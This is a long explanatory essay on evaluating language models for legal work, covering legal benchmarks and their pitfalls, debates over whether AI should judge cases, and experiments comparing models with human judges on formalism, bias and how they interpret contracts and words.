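This comparison sets a high bar, since a candidate can score below the year's best and still be good enough to practise. The five markers also disagreed, giving the same human paper on practice and procedure marks between 69 and 98. On professional ethics, three of the five put Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead of the human.

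A correct prediction can also be weak evidence of good reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of freedom of expression and to explain why. It was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the instructions. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so always guessing "violation" would have done about as well. Three senior law students rated the quality of the model's reasoning, and their ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether its predictions were right.

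Raina and colleagues also had three newer models rate the reasoning. The models' ratings of its thoroughness agreed with one another at 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students' ratings agreed at only 0.09. Each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33. A buyer might take similar grades from three models as confirmation that the grades are right, but the models may all miss the same problems.

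The students' agreement score of 0.09 understates how closely they agreed. They gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and their ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time. Those high ratings also do not fit well with the paper's verdict that the model's analysis was "substantively shallow". Reading the cases gives better evidence for that verdict. In one about photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, the court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point, which decided whether the restriction was proportionate.

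### Evidence in the models' favour

Professionals do not always reject what models write. In a Stanford-led study, law professors preferred models' answers to answers by their own colleagues about 75% of the time. The professors were experts, and so were the people the models beat. It is hard to square this result with the view that a specialist will reliably find a model's legal writing inferior. (Whether legal judgment has qualities that no such test can capture is a separate argument.)

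The models that failed in the Polish and Indian studies also date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. A current model might well pass the Polish exam. The studies are still good evidence that a multiple-choice score does not predict a written one, and that a model grader can miss errors that experts consider disqualifying.

Still, a lawyer needs to know more than which of two answers the professors preferred, because both might be fit to send to a client, or neither. The 75% figure also doesn't show what was wrong with the models' answers in the other quarter of comparisons. If the professors merely found them less elegant, a lawyer could rely on such answers fairly freely, but if some of them stated the wrong limitation period, the lawyer would have to check them all. The length effect in JudgmentBench is another reason for caution about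 preferences in general.

### A reference or a decision criterion

A law firm or court can treat a benchmark score as a reference, meaning one piece of evidence to weigh with others. It can also treat the score as a decision criterion, meaning a threshold that settles by itself whether to rely on a tool. For example, a policy might let staff skip checking the output of any tool that scored above 85%. There are several reasons to avoid such a policy.

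A benchmark's mix of tasks will differ from a law office's. LexGenius gives its seven areas equal weight, so DeepSeek-R1's overall score of 64% would be a poor guide for an office that mostly applies law to facts, a task on which the model scored 46%. JudgmentBench has no tasks in criminal, family or immigration law.

Benchmark questions are also unusually tidy. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that someone with legal training has already selected and ordered the relevant facts and framed the question. They argue that scores on such questions show the upper limit of what a model can do, and that people without lawyers will get worse results because their accounts leave out important facts and bury others. In a small demonstration, they added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from a law-exam benchmark. Accuracy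 generally fell for three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and their ranking changed. With so few questions, some of the change in ranking could be due to chance.

Lou and Shin accept that scores may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer prepares the input, but this happens less often than it might seem. A lawyer may paste a client's rambling email straight into a model, and a judge may have to work from papers written by someone with no legal training. In US state courts, about three-quarters of civil cases involve at least one person without a lawyer.

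Average scores can also hide rare but grave errors. Under the Polish exam's rules, certain fundamental errors disqualify a judgment however many points it earns. Most benchmarks just add up the points, so a missed appeal deadline may lower a tool's score no more than a clumsy summary does. A short test can also miss grave errors entirely. If a tool makes none in 100 test tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a tool with that rate would complete 100 tasks without a grave error about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). In an office that used the tool for 2,000 documents a year, a 3% rate would mean about 60 grave errors annually.

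Test questions can also leak into a model's training text, which researchers call contamination. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. In early trials, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised well-known human rights cases. They switched to judgments published from April 2025 onward, but GPT-5.4's training text ran to August 2025, so it could still have included about half of them. Zubaer and colleagues keep their German cases private and found no sign that any model had memorised the solutions. However, this privacy means outsiders cannot easily check the quality of the questions and marking.

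Familiar test questions can mislead developers even without a leak. Karp and colleagues chose their most elaborate search system because GPT-4.1 scored 88.4% with it on past exam papers. In the live exam, the same combination scored 74%, and a simpler system they tried afterwards scored 84%. The new questions may have been harder, but that would not explain why the simpler system did better.

Finally, a model may answer the same question differently on another day or when the question is worded differently. Juvekar and colleagues warn that their results could shift from one run to the next, or when a vendor updates its model. In LexGenius, changing the prompt to ask GPT-4.1 nano to reason step by step raised its score on applying the law from 31% to 40%. Average scores hide this variation, which matters because a client gets only one answer.

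The people who build legal benchmarks mostly agree that scores should not settle such questions. Chen and colleagues call their benchmark a diagnostic tool, "not a certification for autonomous adjudication", and warn against equating a high score with a judge's professional and moral judgment. Raina and colleagues caution against treating correct predictions as proof of good reasoning. Hu and colleagues want evaluators to examine a model's reasoning, fairness and safety as well as its results. Nagl would let model graders score benchmarks and give students practice feedback, but would have a human examiner read every exam script that counts toward a qualification.

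### What a score can decide

Benchmark scores are still useful for deciding which tools to test. A firm choosing among twenty research tools cannot test them all properly, so it is sensible to use the scores to pick the three or four to try first. The ranking matters more here than the exact figures, though small differences in rank mean little. The most useful benchmark will be the one whose tasks and legal system are closest to the firm's own, even if a larger one is better known.

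Low scores can justify firmer decisions than high ones. A tool that often fails on clean, well-framed questions will probably do no better on a disorganized client file, so a firm can reasonably reject it without a trial. A high score on the same questions is only a reason to test the tool further.

Scores for separate tasks can also help reviewers decide what to check first. The JurisBench results suggest that a judge using one of these models should check the cited articles before polishing the prose. Karp and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and other formal details from appeal files with about 98% accuracy, but in the same project it failed to write an acceptable judgment. Based on those results, a registry could justify trying the model for data entry, with a clerk checking the entries, but not for drafting decisions.

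Benchmark results also suggest that better search won't fix a model's weak legal answers, although a vendor may promote it as the cure. Zubaer and colleagues tested several search methods with seven models. The best method found nearly three times as many of the relevant statutes as the worst, but no method improved a model's essay score by more than 4.1 points out of 100. Even giving the models almost all the statutes cited in the reference solution added only 2 to 6 points. Better search may still be worth buying because it gives the lawyer sources to check.

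Once a firm has a shortlist of tools, it can build its own small benchmark from closed files, subject to its duty of confidentiality. The lawyers who handled those matters know what a good answer looks like and which mistakes would have hurt the client. They can run each task several times, include the client's original emails as well as the tidy summary, and count grave errors separately from the total. They can rerun the same tasks when the vendor changes the underlying model. Fifty such tasks would be too few to certify a tool, but the firm would learn more from them about how the tool handles its own work than from a small difference in public leaderboard scores. The firm would still need a trial with people to measure whether its lawyers work better with the tool.

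## Does legal judgment need something a test cannot measure?

A trial inside a firm can show whether its lawyers work better with a tool. Some legal scholars think that any such trial, however well the firm runs it, would miss part of what clients and litigants need from a lawyer or judge. They put the point in different ways, but most of their arguments draw on four premises:

1. Many legal rules are standards, such as "reasonable" care or "the best interests of the child", and someone has to interpret a standard before it can settle a case.
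2. Whoever interprets it has to understand the facts and the people in context.
3. Lawyers and judges use tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down, about procedure, the particular court and the client.
4. Someone answerable has to give reasons to the person whom the decision affects.

They conclude that a lawyer or judge may rely on a model to find law, summarise files and prepare drafts, but not to make the judgment itself, however high the model scores.

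The conclusion doesn't follow from these four premises alone, because a reader could accept them all and still think that a model can interpret standards and understand people. Two further claims could complete the argument. The capability claim is that models lack the abilities that legal judgment requires, and evidence could refute it. The authority claim is that a human should decide even if a model would decide just as well. No test score can refute the authority claim, because it concerns who is entitled to decide.

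People often switch between the two claims when they say that a model does not "really understand" a case. If the lack of understanding leads to worse decisions, a blind comparison over enough cases should reveal the difference. If it never affects a decision, those who object to it have to explain why a client or litigant should care, and their explanation will be some version of the authority claim.

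### Equity and practical wisdom

Aristotle gave an early version of the argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He observed that laws have to be general but cases vary, so a law that works well in most cases will sometimes produce an injustice. Equity, in his sense, means correcting the law in such a case by deciding as the lawmaker would have if they had known the facts. He compared equity to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent around irregular stones. The opposite of equity is formalism, which means deciding by the letter of the rule and giving little weight to the circumstances or fairness of the case.

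Aristotle shows why judges sometimes need to depart from rules, but he does not show that only humans can do so. In 2019 Re and Solow-Niederman called it an open question whether anyone could "code for equitable correction". But developers do not program language models rule by rule, and the training text includes many judgments in which courts made exceptions. Experiments comparing models with judges can test whether models make exceptions in the right cases.

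Webb (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice*, applies another of Aristotle's ideas, practical wisdom, to lawyers, but leaves aside the ethics of AI judges. A person with practical wisdom notices what matters in a situation, weighs it and acts for the right ends. Webb draws on the American law professor Anthony Kronman, who in 1993 described the ideal lawyer as a wise counsellor. Such a lawyer needs a deep sense of context, including an appreciation of conflicting values that have no common measure. The lawyer also needs enough sympathy to imagine what each choice would be like for the people living with it, and enough detachment to keep feelings in check.

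Webb argues that current tools lack these qualities and that heavy use of them could weaken the same qualities in lawyers. Junior lawyers may acquire judgment partly through the routine work that firms most want to automate, and a novice with a good tool can hide a lack of competence for years. Webb presents this as a risk for researchers to investigate, not as an established effect.

Much of Webb's evidence for the capability claim is old, and Webb acknowledges that findings in this field date quickly. In one 2023 study, for example, an early ChatGPT model confused two provisions of the US tax code. Since then, law professors in the Stanford-led study have usually preferred models' answers to their colleagues'. That study tested written answers, not the handling of a distressed client, so it doesn't address much of Webb's account of practical wisdom. But it is evidence against any general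 claim that models cannot produce sound legal analysis.

### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

Volokh (2019) gave the best-known reply in *Chief Justice Robots*, three years before ChatGPT. He argued that if software could ever write persuasive legal opinions, courts should in principle accept it as a judge, because the quality of the output matters, not the process behind it.

Volokh proposes a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers each complete ten tasks. Ten experts evaluate the results without knowing who produced which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For a would-be AI judge, the experts could be retired judges, and the test would be how often its opinions persuaded them.

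Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness as the standard because experts disagree about what is correct, fair or wise. An evaluator who is persuaded by an opinion has accepted its result as right by their own standards. He also sketches how a program could judge cases this way. It would write the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion scores highest for persuasiveness.

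Volokh uses the same approach to answer Kerr and Mathen, who argued in a 2014 paper that judging means following rules and that "to follow rules is to adopt a particular form of life". On this view, a machine with no childhood or community could produce results that match the rules but could not follow them. Volokh imagines two AI judges. Programmers have given Judge Hal the rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If expert readers found Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He argues similarly that litigants need wise and compassionate judgments, which need not come from a wise and compassionate judge.

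This is a strong answer to the capability claim, but persuasion is a less reliable measure than Volokh suggests. He trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they have decades of practice. Yet the practising lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study no longer favoured the better of two answers once a model had lengthened the weaker one. Panellists who read only the opinions would also miss whatever the opinions left out, such as an inconvenient witness, so they would need to read the full record of each case.

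Persuasive writing is also becoming easier to produce. Re (2024) predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that AI will make judicial opinions cheaper, more diverse and often "less deliberative", and that courts will enter a kind of arms race over persuasion. A polished opinion would then be little evidence that anyone had thought hard about the case.

### A custody dispute between two fit parents

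Suppose two parents separate and cannot agree on where their nine-year-old daughter should live. Both are loving and competent. The mother has a job offer in a city 300 miles away, where the girl's grandparents live. The father wants their daughter to stay near him, her school and her friends. The court must decide based on the child's best interests.

**Interpreting the standard.** The "best interests" standard doesn't specify how to weigh a stable school life against time with grandparents or a higher family income. Two conscientious judges could disagree, and an appeal court might uphold either decision. A model could write a good opinion for each parent. The two opinions would probably score almost the same under Volokh's procedure, so a small difference in persuasiveness could decide where the girl lives. But human judges face the same near-tie, and something equally slight may settle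 it for them. The example supports the premise that someone has to choose between values, but it gives no reason to think a model would choose worse. It also shows a limit of testing, because a benchmark for such cases would have no answer key.

**Understanding people in context.** A judge who talks to the girl might notice that she describes the move in her father's words and ask a question that nobody had planned. A model that receives only the written file cannot do this, but that is a limit on its access to the facts, and a court could in theory let a model conduct the interview. Volokh proposes a separate test for fact-finding, in which human judges and the program watch recorded testimony from cases where the truth is known, perhaps because conclusive evidence surfaced later. That would work for a question such as whether the father often failed to collect his daughter from school,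 but not for where she would be happier, because nobody can observe how her childhood would have gone under the other decision. For the same reason, there is little direct evidence that human judges answer this question well.

**Tacit knowledge.** The mother's lawyer may know that the local judge dislikes late applications, that the court's child psychologist has a five-month waiting list, and that this client says yes when she means no. Webb adds that lawyers also have tacit knowledge of what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, the rules for identifying, applying and changing other rules. Lawyers use these constantly but seldom spell them out, and Webb doubts that models can pick them up unaided. That doubt looks weaker now, because models learn much that their training text only implies. Webb also cites Niblett and Yoon (2024), who point out that the facts of real disputes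 are mostly private and so absent from what a model has learned. The lawyer can type some of these facts into a prompt, but only the ones they realise are relevant.

**Giving reasons.** The parent who loses will want to know why, and will want someone to answer for the decision. Webb, following the legal ethicist Bradley Wendel, argues that the law's legitimacy depends on reasons that one moral agent offers another and can be held to. Webb applies this to lawyers too, because many disputes end without a judge. If the father settles on his lawyer's advice, the lawyer's explanation of the law may be the only one he hears.

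A model can write clear reasons for either result, but those reasons may not describe how it reached its result. Volokh accepts this and replies that human judges often cannot say why they believed one witness over another. He is probably right, but human judges are also accountable for the reasons they give. The father can appeal against those reasons, and lawyers can hold the judge to them in the next case. A judge who knowingly gives false reasons has done something wrong and may face discipline. An appeal court could review a model's reasons too, but only the court that used the model could be held responsible for them.

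### Should a human decide even if a model is as good?

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of a word in an insurance case. But at a 2025 Harvard Law School panel, he opposed letting a model answer the question the court has to decide, partly because of what he called the "ick factor". Many people share that feeling, but they would need a further reason to deny a model's decision to a litigant who prefers one.

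In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their case for human judgment on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions about others should be open to having such decisions made about them. Their main example is the criminal jury, since a juror could one day be a defendant. Similarly, a judge in a custody case lives under the same family law as the parents and could lose a child under it, which a model could not. This exposure may make judges more careful, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would want it even if it didn't, because they see it as part of what makes a court's decision an act of self-government. They accept that machines may come to outperform human experts, and they expect the argument that humans are better at catching errors to weaken.

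One fair objection is that judges and litigants could seldom trade places in practice. A well-paid judge is unlikely to face eviction and may never have met anyone who does. Voters could also choose to let a model decide custody cases, knowing that it might one day decide theirs, and that would be self-government of a kind. But they would have approved the system without considering any particular family, and parents might reasonably want a fellow citizen to consider theirs.

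Huq is more sceptical. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers four grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, their interest in individual treatment, and harm to third parties. Huq found that none of them justified a general right and instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly one made by a tool that has passed proper checks for accuracy and fairness. The article is mainly about predictive tools like those officials use in bail and welfare decisions. Because Huq rejects only a general right, someone could accept that conclusion and still want a human to decide some kinds of case, such as custody.

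### The human judges actually available

Defenders of human judgment sometimes compare an actual model with an ideal judge. Volokh lists ways real judges fall short, including prejudice about race, sex and class, favoritism toward charismatic people, and friendships with the lawyers who appear before them. He cites Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), who found that judges' feelings about litigants often influenced their rulings in ways the law did not permit. Judges are also inconsistent, so the result in the custody case might depend on which judge heard it.

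A model is easier to check for some of these faults. Researchers could give it the custody file, swap the mother and father, and see whether the answer changed. They could not reliably do the same with a human judge, who would remember the case. However, a bias that went undetected in the model might affect every family in the jurisdiction. Human judges' biases vary, and another judge may correct them on appeal. Volokh also concedes that someone who hacked a widely used AI judge could corrupt far more cases than someone who bribed a human one.

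Human judges are scarce too. Brazil's courts have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, according to Harvard Law School, or more than one for every three Brazilians. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, a magazine article for trial lawyers, Ehrlich (2026) calls the pull of AI-drafted rulings "likely irresistible" for overburdened courts. In the custody case, delay is itself a harm. If the judge takes eighteen months, the girl will have spent a seventh of her life waiting, and the temporary arrangement may have become the safest one to keep.

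Scarcity weakens the case for requiring a human in every matter, but it doesn't show which matters could go without one. A court could use models to clear simple, uncontested cases and give judges more time for families like this one. Volokh suggests starting with arbitration, where both sides can agree to an AI decision-maker. That would suit two companies disputing an invoice better than it would suit the parents, because their daughter is the person most affected and hasn't agreed to it.

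Volokh thinks AI judges would need more than good opinions. He says that using them in US federal courts would require a constitutional amendment, and that public refusal to accept them might be reason enough not to use them. He would also allow a council of humans to review the decisions that depend most on fundamental values. So even the leading advocate of judging by output leaves room for the authority claim, although he expects it to matter in only a small share of cases.

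### What better models would leave standing

The claim that models lack an ability legal judgment needs will weaken if models keep improving, and a lawyer who relies on it should be able to say which model, which task and what date. Some apparent gaps in ability will last longer because they are really gaps in information. Even a very capable model cannot account for a client's habit of saying yes when she means no unless its input describes or shows that habit. This part of the argument will also weaken as firms record more meetings and connect models to more files.

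Better models will not make "best interests" precise, so someone will still have to choose between competing values. That is a reason to prefer a human only when combined with the authority claim. The claim is strongest where the state uses its power over someone who has not consented and cannot easily undo the result. It is weakest where the client mainly wants the right answer, as when a company asks whether a supplier's contract renews automatically.

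Lawyers can accept the authority claim and still use models. Webb expects that a lawyer working with a model may one day be demonstrably more expert than a lawyer working alone, and that refusing to use one could then look like incompetence. Even so, Webb would leave ethical authority with the human for now. In document review, for example, a model can flag documents that may be privileged, meaning that the client may be entitled to withhold them from the other side. But deciding whether to claim the privilege can involve law, strategy and ethics at once, and Webb is much warier of letting a model make that decision.

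The demand for answerable reasons also still holds, and it applies to human judges as much as to models. Suppose the judge in the custody case spends two minutes on a model's draft and signs it. The father now has someone to blame, but the judge has not weighed the move against the school and could not honestly explain why the mother won. The father would have good reason to complain even if the draft was excellent and a careful judge would have reached the same result.

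## How do models decide cases and read legal texts compared with judges?

Real cases can't be repeated, so researchers give many judges and a model the same case on paper and compare their decisions. In the experiments below, they usually wrote several versions of a case that differed in one detail, such as how likeable the defendant seemed. If the decisions differ between versions, that detail probably influenced them, even if the judge or model gives other reasons in writing.

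### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs focused on one simple point of law. Spamann and Kloehn varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The defendant's characteristics had a large effect and the precedent had no detectable effect, according to a summary quoted in Bownds's *Decision-making* (2017). Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

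When Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for *Judge AI* (2025), they found the opposite. Whether the lower court had followed precedent affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but none of these attempts worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

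The difference between models and human judges may be smaller than it looks. With 32 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. Spamann and Kloehn also describe the precedent as weak. Judges can give a weak precedent little weight without ignoring the law, and a model that follows it faithfully may be giving it too much.

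Posner offered an explanation for the model's formalism in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School describes in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Judges' published opinions give legal reasons and tend to leave out other motives, so a model trained on them learns what Posner called the "official story" of law. He took the model's likeness to law students as a warning and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but that may be more because students are inexperienced than because they respect precedent.

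### A car accident and the law of two states

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on a drier problem. It reused an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Only one of the two states capped the damages, so the amount awarded could depend on which state's law applied.

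Each judge had to imagine sitting in a third state, either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which on these facts was probably the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases. The judges did so in 52%, about the rate expected from random guessing between the two possible answers. Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, also made no errors, but some other models did.

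The judges probably weren't guessing, though. In an early draft, Klerman and Spamann note that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. A judge who always did that would be right in half the versions, as would one who always applied the law of the place of the accident. In a 2023 blog post, Spamann and Klerman say that judges who should have used the South Dakota standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule.

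Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that some departures may be legitimate discretion. In Wyoming, a judge who applies the law of the parties' home state has either misunderstood the rule or declined to follow it. In South Dakota, the standard requires judges to weigh each state's connections to the dispute. A judge who thinks the crash site matters more than where the parties live may be making a choice that the standard allows, even if most lawyers would choose differently.

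If discretion explained most of the departures, they should have been much more common in South Dakota than in Wyoming. They were only somewhat more common there, and the difference was not statistically significant, though 61 judges are too few to settle the question. Some departures were mistakes. Posner said in the lecture that judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

Klerman and Spamann also varied which side deserved sympathy and found no evidence that this affected decisions. Their result weakens the claim that sympathy influences judges but not models, since that contrast appeared only in the smaller of the two experiments.

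GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it could apply these two states' tests to clear facts. But every version involved the same dispute, and running a model again does not add a new legal problem. The score provides little evidence of how GPT-5 would handle conflicting testimony or a question that no court has answered.

### Law or justice, but no balance between them

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir tested the tension between rules and fairness more directly and on a much larger scale. They ran six experiments with short written cases, collected about 50,000 decisions, and compared three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

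Unlike the humans, the models did not balance law against fairness. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice.

Suppose the law requires two witnesses to sign a will, and only one has signed. Everyone agrees that the will says what the dead man wanted. A human judge might look for a way to uphold it, but would probably hesitate if nobody had witnessed the will and the signature was in doubt. If Katz and Zamir's results carry over to such a case, a model told to follow the law would tend to reject the will, and one told to do justice would tend to uphold it. Whoever wrote the instruction would therefore strongly influence the outcome, and that might be a software vendor whose instructions neither the family nor the judge ever sees.

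These results partly answer whether a model can make equitable exceptions to a rule. The models could set a rule aside when told to, but they did not work out on their own when an exception was justified.

Asking for reasons and showing precedents, two safeguards that courts rely on, changed people's decisions but also had little effect on the models. Courts require reasons partly in the hope that writing them will make judges think harder, but it is risky to assume that the requirement has the same effect on a model.

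Other prompts made models somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Katz and Zamir saw this when they told models to consider sympathy for the litigants or asked them to predict what judges would decide. Posner and Saran had tried much the same with GPT-4o but failed to make it less formalist. The results may differ because of the cases, or because 50,000 decisions can reveal a shift too small to show up in one appeal.

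### Giving the model the court's own doctrine

Some legal tests require a judge to balance competing interests, so a model cannot follow them by applying a rule mechanically. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, asks whether a restriction on a right was proportionate, which means weighing the state's reasons against the harm to the person. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) studied whether that court's doctrine could steer a model working as a judge's assistant.

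Engel and colleagues worry that a language model may have absorbed political bias from its training text, and that lawyers will learn to word their submissions to trigger a favourable answer. A human judge with strong political views still has to justify each decision in terms of established doctrine, which limits how much those views can affect the outcome. Engel and colleagues wanted to know whether requiring a model to justify its decisions in the same way would limit its bias too.

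They used 13 cases about freedom of assembly and asked each model to predict the court's decision and its reasons, under six conditions:

- The model received only a description of the case.
- It also received the court's framework, which asks in turn whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified and what follows.
- A search tool added the most relevant passages from the court's own guide to the right.
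- A different tool added material from a structured map of the court's concepts, tests and precedents.
- The model received the results of both tools, in separate sections.
- The software first merged both sets of results into a plan for analysing the case.

The strongest models produced impressive answers without retrieval, but retrieval brought both their decisions and their reasons significantly closer to the court's. The evidence is clearest for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, because their training ended before the court decided the 13 cases. Newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, may have memorised some of the judgments. Engel and colleagues reply that a model with perfect recall would not gain from retrieval, so any improvement is still evidence that retrieval helps.

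That is a fair reply, but the test had only 13 cases, so each one changes a model's accuracy by nearly eight percentage points. Another model graded the reasons, a method that failed badly in the Polish exam. The test used the court's actual decisions as the benchmark, so a model could score well by reproducing the court's mistakes.

Engel and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Katz and Zamir's finding that precedents made little difference. The reason may be that a precedent adds little useful information to a short invented case, whereas a human rights case involves a series of detailed tests that a model may not reproduce accurately. If so, a judge has more reason to give the model the doctrine when the law is specialised. The judge would still have to check how the model applied it to the facts, which is where GPT-5.4 went wrong in the Turkish prisoner's case.

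### Details that should not matter

A model that ignores sympathy may still respond to other factors that should not matter. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, varying the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence and whether the model had to give an interim view on guilt before its final one. Both factors are known to sway people, including some judges.

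The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments. Giving an interim view also affected them, but not in the way it affects people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Bessis and colleagues tried prompts based on current advice for reducing bias, but these did not reliably remove the effects. In a real case, the order of the evidence might depend only on how a clerk uploaded the files.

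A company's prestige can also affect how much money models award against it. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), Liu gave five models from 2025 an employment discrimination case and changed only the prestige of the company. On average, the models awarded between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much against the prestigious company. Liu's human benchmark, taken from earlier research, was about three times, so prestige affected most of the models less than it affected people.

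However, Gemini 2.5 Flash's individual awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Liu ran each version only ten times per model, so the averages are rough, but the range is wide enough that a single award from this model would have been almost worthless as guidance. Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions varied far less than people's, but Liu's results suggest that this does not hold for every kind of legal decision.

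### Asking a model what a word means

Judges can also use a model more narrowly, to interpret a word. U.S. judges often give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning, which is how a typical speaker of American English would understand them. To find that meaning, they use intuition, dictionaries and sometimes surveys or large searchable collections of text.

The appeals judge Kevin Newsom, who objects to AI rulings, has described asking models about ordinary meaning in two concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result. The 2024 case of Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co. concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. The contractor's insurance covered "landscaping", so Newsom asked models for the word's ordinary meaning. He found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. In United States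 v. Deleon, later that year, he asked several models about "physically restrained", because the court had to decide whether the phrase covered threatening someone with a gun.

Newsom mainly argued that models learn from writing as varied as novels, dissertations, gossip magazines and online comments. He therefore expected them to make useful predictions about how ordinary people use words. In Deleon he was more cautious and described models as an aid alongside dictionaries.

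A recent experiment on contracts offers stronger support for using models to read legal texts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real signed contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the term. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and models 88%.

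Arbel and Hoffman also checked that the models were using the contract and not just general knowledge. Accuracy fell when they withheld the rest of the contract, and the predictions changed when they rewrote other terms to shift bargaining power from one side to the other. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the specific wording. The models also did well on more than 100 further contracts.

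The 88% figure is an average over ordinary and unusual terms. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. That was still better than any human group. But a party who goes to court over a missing term may well be claiming that the deal was unusual. If the claim is true, a judge who relied on the models would be wrong about 40% of the time.

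The experiment hid terms that the parties had agreed on, so there was an answer to find. In a real dispute, the contract may lack a term because the parties never thought about the problem or couldn't agree on it. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their argument does not cover deliberate disagreement. They think overlooked terms are probably just as predictable as hidden ones, but an experiment that hides signed terms cannot prove that. They propose only that a court could treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest.

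**Answers that change with the question.** A model might predict contract terms well and still be a poor guide to what ordinary people mean by a word. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a policy covered car accessories, and an accident had damaged a satellite navigation system inside the car. An earlier study had asked 1,338 Americans whether the policyholders in these disputes were covered.

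Purushothama and colleagues put each dispute to 15 models in nine different wordings. They changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", swapped the order of two multiple-choice options, and asked whether the person was *not* covered instead of whether he was, which should reverse the answer. None of these changes alters the facts or the policy, but small changes in format sometimes led the models to very different conclusions. Even the best results correlated only moderately with people's answers.

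Purushothama and colleagues also describe a similar result from Choi, who took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work, generated 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that the wording considerably affected the answers. A lawyer could exploit this by asking the question in dozens of ways and showing the court only the answer that helped the client.

Fourteen of the 15 models in the insurance study were open models of various sizes, and the other was GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The researchers also made the models begin their answers with yes or no, whereas Newsom asked open questions. The best models of late 2026 may well answer more consistently, but a judge who wanted to rely on one would need evidence of that, and could get some by asking the question in several ways.

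Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that using models to interpret legal texts faces two separate problems. The first is reliability. They re-examined examples that supporters had published and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could change the answer, often enough to alter the result of a case. The second is that even stable answers may not measure the right thing, just as a survey of people who eat breakfast cereal could produce a very precise average guess at the sun's temperature without measuring it.

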